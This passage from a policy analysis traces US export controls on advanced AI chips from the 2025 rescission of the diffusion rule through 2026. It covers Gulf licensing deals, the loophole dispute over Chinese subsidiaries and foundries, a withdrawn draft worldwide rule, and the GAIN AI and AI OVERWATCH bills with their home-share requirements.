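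There appears to be no public evidence that an American developer has trained a frontier model outside the allied list, but the companies disclose so little that this is only weak evidence that none has. National statistics do not help either. Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard shows the United States and China with nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, but it assigns each model to its developer's country, so a model that Google trained in India would count as American. Chinese developers train in China, which is outside the allied list, and also rent chips in other countries. It is not publicly known whether they have run anything in those countries at the scale of the leading American models.

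The training ban would probably have moved little work in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing power that year for research and training and half for serving users. It also estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A company can keep its largest training runs at home and still have plenty of other work for its foreign chips. Converge Digest describes Stargate UAE as a platform for running models quickly for nearby users and for scientific work.

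But the site is projected to have the computing power of 2.02 million H100s, more than OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization, it would reach the ban's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 35 hours.

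## The withdrawal of May 2025 and the eighteen months before repeal

The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply with it. Chipmakers and cloud companies had lobbied against the rule since before BIS released it. The AI developer Anthropic argued for keeping it.

### Complaints about lost sales and haste

The industry's first objections concerned markets and procedure. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the rule rushed, and its chief executive, John Neuffer, said it risked handing important markets to competitors. Another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, asked the incoming administration to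 withdraw it.

Officials replied that they had consulted companies. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department had "taken pains" to hear from industry, and Jake Sullivan said agencies had taken companies' views into account during eight months of meetings. But BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, without first publishing a proposed text for comment. Raimondo expected the next administration to make changes after reading the public comments, which were due by May 15. Another official said BIS had not waited because buyers, including Chinese ones, would have stockpiled chips, as Huawei had done before earlier controls.

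Nvidia and Oracle pressed President Trump hardest to drop the rule, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by the investor news site TipRanks. Microsoft asked for amendments, and its president, Brad Smith, warned that leaving the rule unchanged would be a "strategic misstep".

### Complaints about the location shares

Oracle made the most detailed public case against the shares. In *America Last* (Glueck, 2025), Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the company, objected to letting a company send more chips abroad if it installed more in the United States for any purpose, such as business software or games. He argued that a given number of chips in a country is either dangerous or not, regardless of how many the owner has at home.

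This is a good objection if the concern is what one cluster could do, but a weaker one if the aim is to keep most of the industry's computing power in the United States. Glueck also wrote, incorrectly, that BIS had not tied the total to any specific kind of chip. Only chips above the 3A090.a threshold counted.

The 7% limit was a ceiling, so a company could have put 1% of its computing power in each of 25 countries, and different companies could have chosen different countries. Glueck divided 25 by 7 and calculated that the limit shrank 143 countries to about three and a half, but his conclusion that most countries would get no chips under universal approvals does not follow. His point about allies was sounder, because a company that used its whole 25% outside the allied list would have had only 25% left for all 18 allies together.

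Another project at stake was Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, which the company feared would break the 7% limit, according to TipRanks. Recent data centers in Epoch AI's site data cost $33,000 per H100-equivalent, so the investment would buy about 197,000 H100-equivalents if all of it went into such data centers. To keep that within 7% of its total, Oracle would have needed about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It owned about 1 million at the end of 2025 and, on the projection used above, would have about 2.7 million a year later. So the limit might have delayed the project more than prevented it.

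Glueck also objected to the security conditions for validated companies. He wrote that no data center outside the United States met FedRAMP High, because it requires data centers to be under American jurisdiction. BIS had asked for standards "consistent with" FedRAMP High, and almost certainly did not mean to include a requirement that no foreign site could meet, but a company applying for approval would have wanted BIS to confirm that in writing.

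In January, Glueck had attacked a draft of the rule in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) and proposed an alternative. He wrote that companies choose sites for their power and bandwidth, and that most of the chips in their data centers do ordinary commercial work. He wanted BIS to regulate only the few sites large enough for frontier training, which use too much electricity to hide. That would have fit the purpose of the training ban better than a limit on a company's whole fleet, but it would have done nothing to keep ordinary AI computing in the United States.

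### Complaints about the country groups

Governments left off the allied list objected to their exclusion. The list included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. In a joint statement on the day BIS released the rule, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič expressed concern about the restrictions on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split was awkward for a single market, because a company moving a server from Germany to Poland would have been reexporting it to a country under stricter rules.

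Glueck made the same complaint on behalf of Oracle's customers. He noted that Poland and Switzerland were on the list in a leaked draft but not in the final version two weeks later, and that BIS had put Israel in the same group as Yemen.

BIS could have addressed these complaints without changing any of the percentage limits. If it had added Poland to the list, an American company's chips there would have counted only toward the 50% limit. Oracle's objection to the percentage limits would have remained, because they would still have restricted what it could build in Malaysia.

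### Anthropic's case for the rule

In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on April 29, Anthropic wrote that it "strongly supports" the rule. It accepted only changes that would further limit China's access to chips or help ensure that the AI buildout "takes place in America and by American firms". The company feared that AI data centers would move abroad, as other industries had. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%, and Chinese companies had come to dominate solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, both of which Americans first developed. Anthropic also warned that delaying the rule would give China time to smuggle in chips through other countries.

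Anthropic proposed a lower export threshold for countries in the middle group, tighter rules against smuggling and more money for enforcement, according to the news site Newsio (2025). An Nvidia spokesperson replied that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI".

Both companies had commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia wanted to sell chips in as many countries as possible. Anthropic competed with Chinese developers and owned very few of the chips it used, so the shares would have constrained its cloud suppliers more than Anthropic itself.

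### The announcement of May 13, 2025

The administration announced its decision to rescind the rule before the comment period had ended. In a BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The press release does not mention the location shares or the training ban. AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) described the decision as a response to complaints from the tech industry and other countries.

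Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalizing the rescission and, at some later time, a replacement rule.

BIS published two versions of the press release. In a PDF dated May 12, the department wrote that it had "initiated" a rescission, but on the web page of May 13 it wrote "announced." The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the versions a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The law firm Akin Gump used "initiated" in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), and added on May 16 that BIS had updated the release. "Initiated" is more accurate, because an agency cannot remove a regulation with a press release, and the department later told GAO that it had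 only begun the process.

### Guidance issued the same day

BIS also published three guidance documents on May 13, which Akin Gump summarized. One was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It concerned cases in which someone knows that a model will serve weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence or a military-intelligence user. In such cases BIS could require a license for:

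- exporting advanced chips to anyone, in any country, who will use them to train the model for such a company;
- letting someone use chips already in a foreign country for that training;
- any support or service by a "U.S. person" that may assist the training.

BIS added that it might blacklist foreign companies for such training even if they had broken no rule. Unlike the diffusion rule's training ban, the statement had no threshold of operations and no list of permitted countries. It applied based on who the model was for and what it would do. An American developer could train its own model in Brazil, at any scale, without being covered.

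The second document listed signs that a buyer might pass chips on illegally, and checks for companies to make on new customers and on businesses that rent out computing power. BIS advised exporters to ask customers for written assurances, and to treat a refusal as a possible warning sign. In the third, BIS warned that anyone using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, might be breaking American law, because Chinese companies had probably designed or made the chips in violation of export controls.

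These documents did not replace the rule's limits on chip sales. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, judged in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that the guidance had been less effective because it lacked binding restrictions.

### A replacement that did not come

Officials disagreed about what should follow. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described several competing factions in the administration and said that the rule might be repealed without a replacement, or that the government might make separate deals with individual governments. According to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, the White House still had not decided that summer whether to replace the rule.

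BIS sent a rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported that the bureau's published plan was to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and create a simpler framework for exporting American AI. On March 13, BIS withdrew the rule it had submitted, according to the same blog's *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In April, Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) described BIS as short of staff and policy direction, with a growing backlog.

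Meanwhile the diffusion rule, including its location shares, stayed in the regulations. In January 2026 BIS amended one of the sections that the rule had rewritten, while telling officials not to enforce other parts of that section. The amendment, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), changed how officials would review some chip sales to China.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO in November 2025 whether the department should have submitted the announcement to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit each new rule before it takes effect and gives Congress 60 days to use a fast procedure for striking it down.

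GAO answered on May 12, 2026. It agreed with the department that the planned rescission was not yet a final action. But it concluded that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect" and that the decision not to enforce it was also a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

The department had argued that it was only exercising its enforcement discretion, and cited an earlier GAO decision on a "zero-tolerance" policy for prosecuting illegal entry. GAO replied that the policy had changed only how prosecutors used their resources, not the immigration laws. The department, by contrast, had suspended a whole set of duties for every company. It had also told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it harder to present the decision as an internal matter.

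The decision had little practical effect because GAO could not force the department to submit anything. Even if Congress had voted to strike down the non-enforcement policy, President Trump could have vetoed the resolution.

### Planning a data center under an unenforced rule

BIS's practice differed most from the written law in countries for which companies had needed no license before 2025. The table shows the position of an American company without validated status that wanted to install many advanced chips in its own data center.

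| Site | On paper until November 2026 | In practice after May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Certification under the exception for allies | No license |
| Brazil | License | No license |
| Saudi Arabia | License | License, as since 2023 |

The main legal risk in Brazil came from the worldwide license requirement, not the 7% limit, which bound only companies with universal status. The regulations still prohibited a company from sending 50,000 H100s to São Paulo without a license, even though BIS had in effect told companies that they could.

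The law firm Pillsbury pointed out after GAO's decision that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A shipment in June 2025 would therefore have remained open to a penalty until June 2030, more than a year into the next president's term. Pillsbury also mentioned General Prohibition 10, which bans people from dealing with an item they know was exported illegally. The ban can cover selling, financing or servicing the item, so a lender or repair contractor might also have had to consider how the chips had reached Brazil.

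A penalty was unlikely. A company could have cited the press release in its defense, and few officials would want to argue in court that the company should not have relied on it. Pillsbury still advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the diffusion rule and to decide case by case how much risk to accept.

The greater problem for a new site was probably the promised replacement rule, because the announcement did not rule out a new limit on location. Construction took about two years, so a company that chose a site in May 2025 would have installed its chips in 2027, under rules that BIS had not yet written. It could protect itself by building in the United States or an allied country, or by building in stages.

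### The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries

In May 2026 the unrepealed text caused a more serious problem. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China had needed a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule moved this requirement from a section on particular buyers to § 742.6, as part of the new worldwide license requirement. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. If this meant BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement, an Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia might no longer need a license for those chips. The requirement for less powerful chips was not in doubt, because BIS had left it in the old section.

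Someone outside the administration set out this reasoning in an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened", dated Friday, May 29. The memo spread quickly through the government. That Sunday, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS wrote that the 2023 requirement still applied because it was older than the diffusion rule, and that the non-enforcement policy had never covered sales to companies headquartered in China, Macau or the arms-embargoed countries.

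Officials disagreed about whether this was a clarification or a change. In the June 2026 Bloomberg report *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, Hawkins quoted a BIS official who said the gap had never existed and that anyone who had shipped without a license had broken the law. Other Trump officials and some export lawyers thought such sales had been legal until that Sunday.

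Some evidence supported BIS's position. Hawkins reported that some companies had continued to apply for licenses to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. BIS's January 2026 rule had also kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies in other countries. But that presumption governs how officials decide an application, not whether a company must apply, and BIS would still have needed it for a Chinese subsidiary in Saudi Arabia.

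BIS's own announcement in May 2025 is evidence against the agency, because BIS told officials not to enforce the rule and made no exception for Chinese buyers. GAO read this as a "blanket" policy less than three weeks before the guidance came out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thought companies could have broken the rules inadvertently because they did not know how to apply the policy. BIS may always have intended to keep the 2023 requirement, but it waited a year to explain this to exporters.

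Nobody has established how many chips went through the gap, and Hawkins wrote that it was unclear whether any such sales had occurred. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reports an estimate of hundreds of thousands from a single chip industry source. By TPP, even 200,000 GB300s would equal about 760,000 H100s, some 15 times the diffusion rule's three-year quota for one country.

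Nvidia said it could not have made such shipments itself, because the department had sent it a letter requiring a license. AMD faced similar controls. The doubt concerned the companies that build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers, which is how customers usually buy the chips. An Nvidia spokesperson said these partners had always acted as though there were no loophole. BIS later confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that its guidance covered servers as well as chips.

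The guidance drew praise and criticism in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the administration was right to close the loophole, implying that there had been one (Moolenaar, 2026). In *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure to Close AI Chip Loophole*, the Democratic senators Warren and Andy Kim said the administration might have accidentally let America's best chips reach Chinese companies.

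Burnham objected to another part of the guidance, in which BIS wrote that, "until further notice", genuine data center operators need not stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance. He read this as a sign that American companies had sold chips to Chinese firms without licenses, and he wanted the government to start taking away access to those chips. The sentence is weaker evidence than he suggests, since BIS might have included it to reassure operators without knowing of any particular sale. But it did allow a Chinese company that had bought chips that year to keep using them for the time being.

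### The gap for chip factories

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the guidance left a second gap open. It emerged in 2024 that TSMC had made AI processors, possibly millions of them, for a company that passed them to Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule on foundries, which make chips designed by other companies. A foundry had to presume that an advanced chip needed an export license unless the foundry had made certain checks.

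That rule relied on the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement and did not itself require a license for any country. If a front company in Singapore orders AI chips from TSMC, the foundry must presume that the chips are controlled, but this makes no difference when controlled chips can go to Singapore without a license. The requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers helps only if TSMC knows who is behind the order, which a front company is meant to hide.

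BIS also denied that this gap existed, and said it had not withdrawn any part of the foundry rule. Saif Khan, who had worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Bloomberg that the problem was that the two rules were no longer legally connected. Representative Young Kim, who chairs a House subcommittee on Asia, raised the issue of Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries and foundries with Kessler at a hearing on July 14, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026).

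Three days later, Warren wrote to Kessler (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She noted that he had testified that supplying a Chinese front company would be illegal, but had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide license requirement. Kessler's answer missed the main point of the foundry rule, which was to make TSMC check its customer before shipping. Warren also noticed that BIS had first posted its June questions and answers under a file name beginning "fdd", the initials of the foundry due diligence rule, and had then renamed the file. She asked for all drafts by August 7, and for any letters telling companies whether they needed licenses by the same date.

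BIS formalized the rescission on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after announcing it.

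## Licenses, bilateral deals and bills since May 2025

After May 2025, an American company planning a foreign data center had to find out whether the chips needed a license and, if so, what the US government would want in return. It no longer had to calculate what share of its computing power the site would hold. In practice, whether the chips needed a license depended on the country. Chips for the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia still needed one, while chips for Norway or Brazil did not.

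The law firm Steptoe reported speculation in 2025 that chip access would become part of trade talks, and thought countries left off the allied list might use them to get better terms. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed further options: worldwide licensing with no favored countries, an end to exceptions for small orders, and new controls on smuggling routes such as Southeast Asia. Officials pursued all of these ideas over the next eighteen months. They made deals with Gulf governments in 2025, drafted and dropped a worldwide rule in early 2026, and tightened the rules for several Southeast Asian countries in November 2026.

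### How officials decide one application

The exporter applies for the license, so for a foreign-owned data center the applicant is usually the company that supplies the chips or servers. An American cloud company that ships chips to its own foreign data center applies itself. The applicant states which chips will go to which buyer, in what quantity and for what use.

BIS then sends the application to the Defense, Energy and State departments. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, gives them 30 days to recommend a decision. If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which a Commerce Department official chairs. A department that objects to the outcome can appeal to more senior officials, and finally to the president. The order allows 90 days for the whole process, but that excludes the time the US government spends seeking assurances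 from a foreign government, which may well be the slowest part for a large data center in the Gulf.

Officials can attach a wide range of conditions to an approval. For example, the rule BIS issued in January 2026 on chip sales to China required an applicant to describe the buyer's physical security and list the remote customers expected from China and seven other places. If the buyer rented out computing power, the applicant also had to verify that nobody would pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. BIS could write similar terms, or a ban on large training runs, into the license for a single data center in Saudi Arabia, even though it no longer enforced a general training ban.

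The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to keep license applications confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing the information is in the national interest. For ordinary licenses, the public therefore depends on what the Commerce Department and the companies choose to announce. Under the diffusion rule, by contrast, BIS would have published a list of approved data centers.

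Case-by-case licensing also made planning harder. Under the diffusion rule, a company with universal status and a million H100-equivalents could have calculated that it was allowed to put 70,000 of them in the United Arab Emirates. With case-by-case licensing, the same company might get permission for 300,000 or for none, and it could not learn much from a competitor's license because the terms were secret.

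### The approvals for G42 and Humain

The best-known approvals, for sales to G42 and the Saudi AI company Humain, came on November 19, 2025, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with them.

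Measured by TPP, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s. When officials announced the approvals, the diffusion rule would have limited a company approved for one country to 100,000 H100s, rising to 120,000 in January 2026 and 170,000 in April. Each approval was therefore about a third over the old limit when announced, but would have been well within it five months later. The approvals were small compared with the companies' plans. G42's chips would fill less than half of the first phase of Stargate UAE, which is 200 megawatts.

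Under the May 2025 deal, G42 was to get about a fifth of the Emirates' chip imports, or about 100,000 chips a year, and American companies the rest. The November approval was entirely for G42 and covered about a third of its share for one year. The department's statement did not tie that approval to a larger number of chips for American companies, which would have needed their own licenses. The statement also did not mention an ownership split for Saudi Arabia.

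The approvals marked a change in policy. According to American Bazaar, the US government had previously opposed direct exports to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf because it feared the technology would reach China through them.

The distinction between American and local chips is less clear in practice, because an American company can be the main user of chips it does not own. In a press release the next day, G42 (2025) described Stargate UAE as a cluster it was building for OpenAI and said the approval would speed up the project. Some chips in the Emirati share may therefore run an American company's models.

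Both Gulf states agreed to invest in the United States as part of their chip deals, according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments* describes licenses for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American maker of AI chips, that reportedly required the buyer's country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home. The Commerce Department's November statement does not mention investment, so the agreement to invest is better established than the ratio.

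If the ratio is correct, it resembles the diffusion rule's 50% share, except that it applies to a foreign country's money rather than an American company's chips. The rule's shares would have required a company with a 1-gigawatt campus in the Emirates to have at least 7.1 gigawatts in the United States, including chips it already had there. Dollar-for-dollar matching for a campus of that size would fund about one gigawatt in the United States, assuming similar costs.

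The money might not add that much. A Gulf fund could buy a stake in an American data center that other investors would have paid for anyway. It could also spend the money on land and power equipment, which would not directly raise the number of chips in the country.

3DTested overstates the burden when it argues that similar terms elsewhere would in effect double companies' costs, because an investor in an American data center owns an asset that should earn a return. American Bazaar values 35,000 GB300s at about $1 billion, so a buyer would have to invest another $1 billion in American projects for the chips alone. That investment costs the buyer the difference between what it earns and what the money could have earned elsewhere. A rich sovereign fund can bear this easily, but a company in a poorer country might be unable to raise the second $1 billion.

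**Training and running models.** In its statement, the department did not distinguish between training models and running them. G42 describes Stargate UAE as a "compute cluster", a term that could cover either. The licenses may contain an unannounced limit on training. If they don't, neither the announced approvals nor any general rule that BIS was enforcing would have stopped OpenAI from training a frontier model on G42's chips.

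The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as a regulatory precedent and part of a broader "Compute Diplomacy". The approvals do not bind officials in later cases, since a license covers only its own parties. But the Commerce Department said in March 2026 that it was discussing how to formalize the approach it had taken in the Gulf, which suggests that it saw the deals as a model.

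### The AI Action Plan and the export program

The department justified the Gulf approvals by citing the AI Action Plan, which the White House had published on July 23, 2025. The plan treats exports mainly as a way to make other countries rely on American technology, and domestic data centers mainly as a matter of permits and electricity. It sets no minimum share of computing power that must be located in the United States. It recommends that officials explore features that verify a chip's location, to make sure chips are not in countries of concern. Such features could show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but they would not limit how many chips a company put in Malaysia.

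On the same day, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for exporting "full-stack" AI packages. A group of companies can propose a package that combines chips, data center equipment, models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The companies must explain who would build, own and operate the data centers. Officials choose priority packages, which can receive government help such as loans and loan guarantees. In October 2025, the department asked the public for advice on running the program.

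The program can affect where companies build by making some foreign projects cheaper to finance. A package with a data center in Kenya, for example, might get a federal loan that the same companies could not get from a bank. But the order requires every package to comply with export controls, so a selected package may still need a license. In late 2026, a package that sent Nvidia's leading chips to a Saudi company still needed approval from BIS.

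The AI Action Plan led to less on licensing. BIS drafted and then withdrew a worldwide rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" in early 2026. The rule it issued that November dealt mainly with remote access and diversion to China, and did not create a general system for setting how many chips each country could have.

### The draft worldwide rule of 2026

A week after the draft went to other agencies for review, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft would require American permission for almost all exports of AI chips, to any country. The Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis saw a document whose conditions depended on the number of chips. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described a further step for projects with more than 1,000 chips.

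| Number of chips | Reported condition |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Possibly a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that kept them from joining a larger cluster |
| More than 1,000 | Probably advance approval from the US government before the license application |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits from US export control officials as well |
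| 200,000 or more | Possibly investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

Unlike the diffusion rule, this draft gave close allies no general exemption, according to Alper and Nellis. Under the diffusion rule, a French company could have bought any number of chips once certified, but the draft might have required its government to negotiate with Washington. The draft also did not restrict model weights.

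The reports do not mention any requirement that American companies keep a share of their computing power at home. Officials would instead have tried to bring foreign money into American data centers, as they had in the Gulf. Alper and Nellis wrote that the assurances would be required of "foreign firms", so it is unclear whether an American company's own data center in France would have faced the same steps.

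The thresholds would also have been much looser than the old quotas if officials counted chips. The total TPP of 200,000 GB300s is more than twice the diffusion rule's 2027 quota for a company approved in one country. Unlike a threshold in TPP, a threshold in chips allows more computing power with each new chip generation. If the 200,000 applied to each site or buyer rather than to a whole country, a government could also have avoided the investment requirement by dividing a large project among several companies.

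Saif Khan, the former Biden official, told Reuters that the draft could help the government stop diversion to China and make the largest foreign clusters more secure. But he thought the worldwide license requirement was too broad and raised concerns that officials wanted leverage over allies more than security. The investment option supports that concern, because investing in American data centers does not protect chips abroad, although it does serve the aim of keeping more computing power in the United States.

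After the first reports, the department confirmed that it was discussing new rules and promised not to return to Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework. It withdrew the draft the following week, and an official told Reuters that it had only been a draft and that all the reported discussions were preliminary. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected differing views in the administration on how to combine AI supremacy with national security. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) noted that the government's notice gave no reason.

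### Chip sales to China and supply in the United States

One regulation from this period did tie exports to the amount of computing power in the United States. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau case by case, if the exporter met several conditions. One was a ratio for each product:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

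Both totals cover the period from the product's first commercial shipments in the United States to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers for use in the United States, it could export at most 300,000 to China and Macau, a third of the combined 900,000. Chips that American companies installed in Norway or Brazil would not count toward either total.

This 50% limit applies to a chipmaker's sales of one product to China. Unlike the 50% limit in the diffusion rule, it does not affect where an American cloud company puts its own chips. The limit would also stop rising once American customers bought only newer chips instead of H200s, even if total American computing power kept growing quickly.

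The exporter also had to show that the sales would not delay any American order for use in the United States or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. These conditions protect supply at home more directly than the ratio does, since a chipmaker could meet the ratio while American customers were still waiting. In March, Alper and Nellis reported that the security requirements were holding up shipments and might lead China to give up on the purchases.

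### The GAIN AI Act and priority for American buyers

Members of Congress had proposed something similar before BIS wrote its China rule. In September 2025, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, submitted the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), the text in the Congressional Record, would require a chipmaker to offer advanced chips to American buyers on the same terms for at least 15 business days before selling them to a country under an arms embargo. The chipmaker would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and was not giving foreign buyers better prices.

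The same rules covered any country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or planning to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. Companies could not tell from the text alone which countries these were. The September amendment also required licenses for exports to most countries outside three groups of American partners. It had no exemption for trusted American companies and did not require companies to keep a minimum share of their computing power in the United States.

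The amendment would have given "United States persons" priority in buying the chips without requiring them to install the chips in the United States. A cloud company could have used that priority to buy chips that would otherwise have gone to a Chinese buyer and then, with any license it needed, put them in Malaysia. BIS closed that gap in its own China rule by counting only chips for use in the United States.

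Microsoft supported the amendment, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). White House adviser David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration thought the measure would undermine its plan to flood world markets with American chips and conflict with its recent deals on sales to China.

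The Senate included a version of the act in the defense bill it passed on October 9, as part of a package of noncontroversial amendments, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House bill had no such provision, and the final defense act for fiscal 2026 left it out.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that the measure would have revived key features of the diffusion rule, and compares the measure's right of first refusal with that rule. The comparison is weak because the diffusion rule gave American customers no right to buy chips first. A separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), most closely resembles the rule. Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced it on November 6.

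That bill added an exemption for "trusted" American companies. They could send chips to any country outside the arms-embargoed and similar groups without the usual licenses, as long as they kept ownership and control of the chips. To qualify, a company would have to:

- keep at least half of the total TPP of its covered chips in the United States;
- have no more than 10% of its ownership in the hands of entities based mainly in countries of concern;
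- meet security standards set by BIS;
- pass an annual audit or attest that it met these conditions.

Under the bill, the company "may not transfer or install a majority" of its computing power abroad. BIS would also have to include a preference for chips from factories that support a revival of American manufacturing.

The bill's exemption covers licenses under §§ 742.4 and 744.23 of the export regulations, but the main license requirement for advanced chips is in § 742.6. Read literally, the bill would still have required trusted companies to get that license. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the next bills to use the same exemption refer to § 742.6.

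The Senate referred the November bill to its Banking Committee. A related House bill also restricts how much computing power a trusted company may place abroad, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 5885*.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act and the return of the home share

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would give Congress a role in chip sales to China and a few other countries. Its Republican sponsors, led by Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025. BIS would have to show Congress each license application at least 30 days before approving it, and certify that the sale would not reduce America's lead over the buyer's country in "total nationally-installed processing power". That test depends on where chips are, so an American company's chips in Abu Dhabi would presumably not count toward the American total.

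The act contains the same exemption for trusted American companies, with the same ban on placing a majority of their computing power abroad. It sets no limit for any single country or for all countries outside the allied list combined, and it does not restrict training.

The absence of a country limit makes a large difference. A company with a million H100-equivalents could put up to 500,000 in the United Arab Emirates if it had no other chips abroad, compared with 70,000 under the diffusion rule. To own every chip planned for Stargate UAE, about 2.02 million H100-equivalents, a company would need a fleet of

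2.02 million ÷ 0.5 = 4.04 million H100-equivalents.

The 7% limit would have required 28.9 million. Under the projection used earlier, Oracle would have about 6.8 million at the end of 2027, so it could own the whole site and still place about 1.4 million more in other foreign countries.

The home share condition would probably barely constrain the largest companies, since as a group they already have most of their computing power in the United States. A company that disliked the condition could also decline trusted status and apply for ordinary licenses. The condition would matter more if American power shortages pushed most new construction abroad.

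The exemption would also affect who owns foreign data centers. Chips that G42 bought for OpenAI would not qualify, because no trusted American company would own them. If Oracle bought the chips and ran them itself in the same building, they could be shipped without the usual license. A host government that wanted chips quickly would therefore have a reason to prefer an American owner, a reason that the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain did not provide.

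The House text defines only six countries as being of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Under its exemption, a trusted company could therefore have sent chips to Lebanon, which is under an American arms embargo, without the usual chip license. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced on April 30, excludes every arms-embargoed country, as well as Hong Kong and Macau, from the exemption. Both versions direct BIS to consider extending the exemption to allies, but neither gives a Japanese or French company the right to apply that it had under the diffusion rule.

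| Proposal | Share a trusted company must keep in the United States | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI amendment, September 2025 | None, and no exemption | The Senate passed a version in its defense bill, but the final act left it out |
| GAIN AI Act, Senate bill, November 2025 | At least 50% | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, House bill, December 2025 | At least 50% | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 |
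| AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate bill, April 2026 | At least 50% | Added to the Senate's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 |

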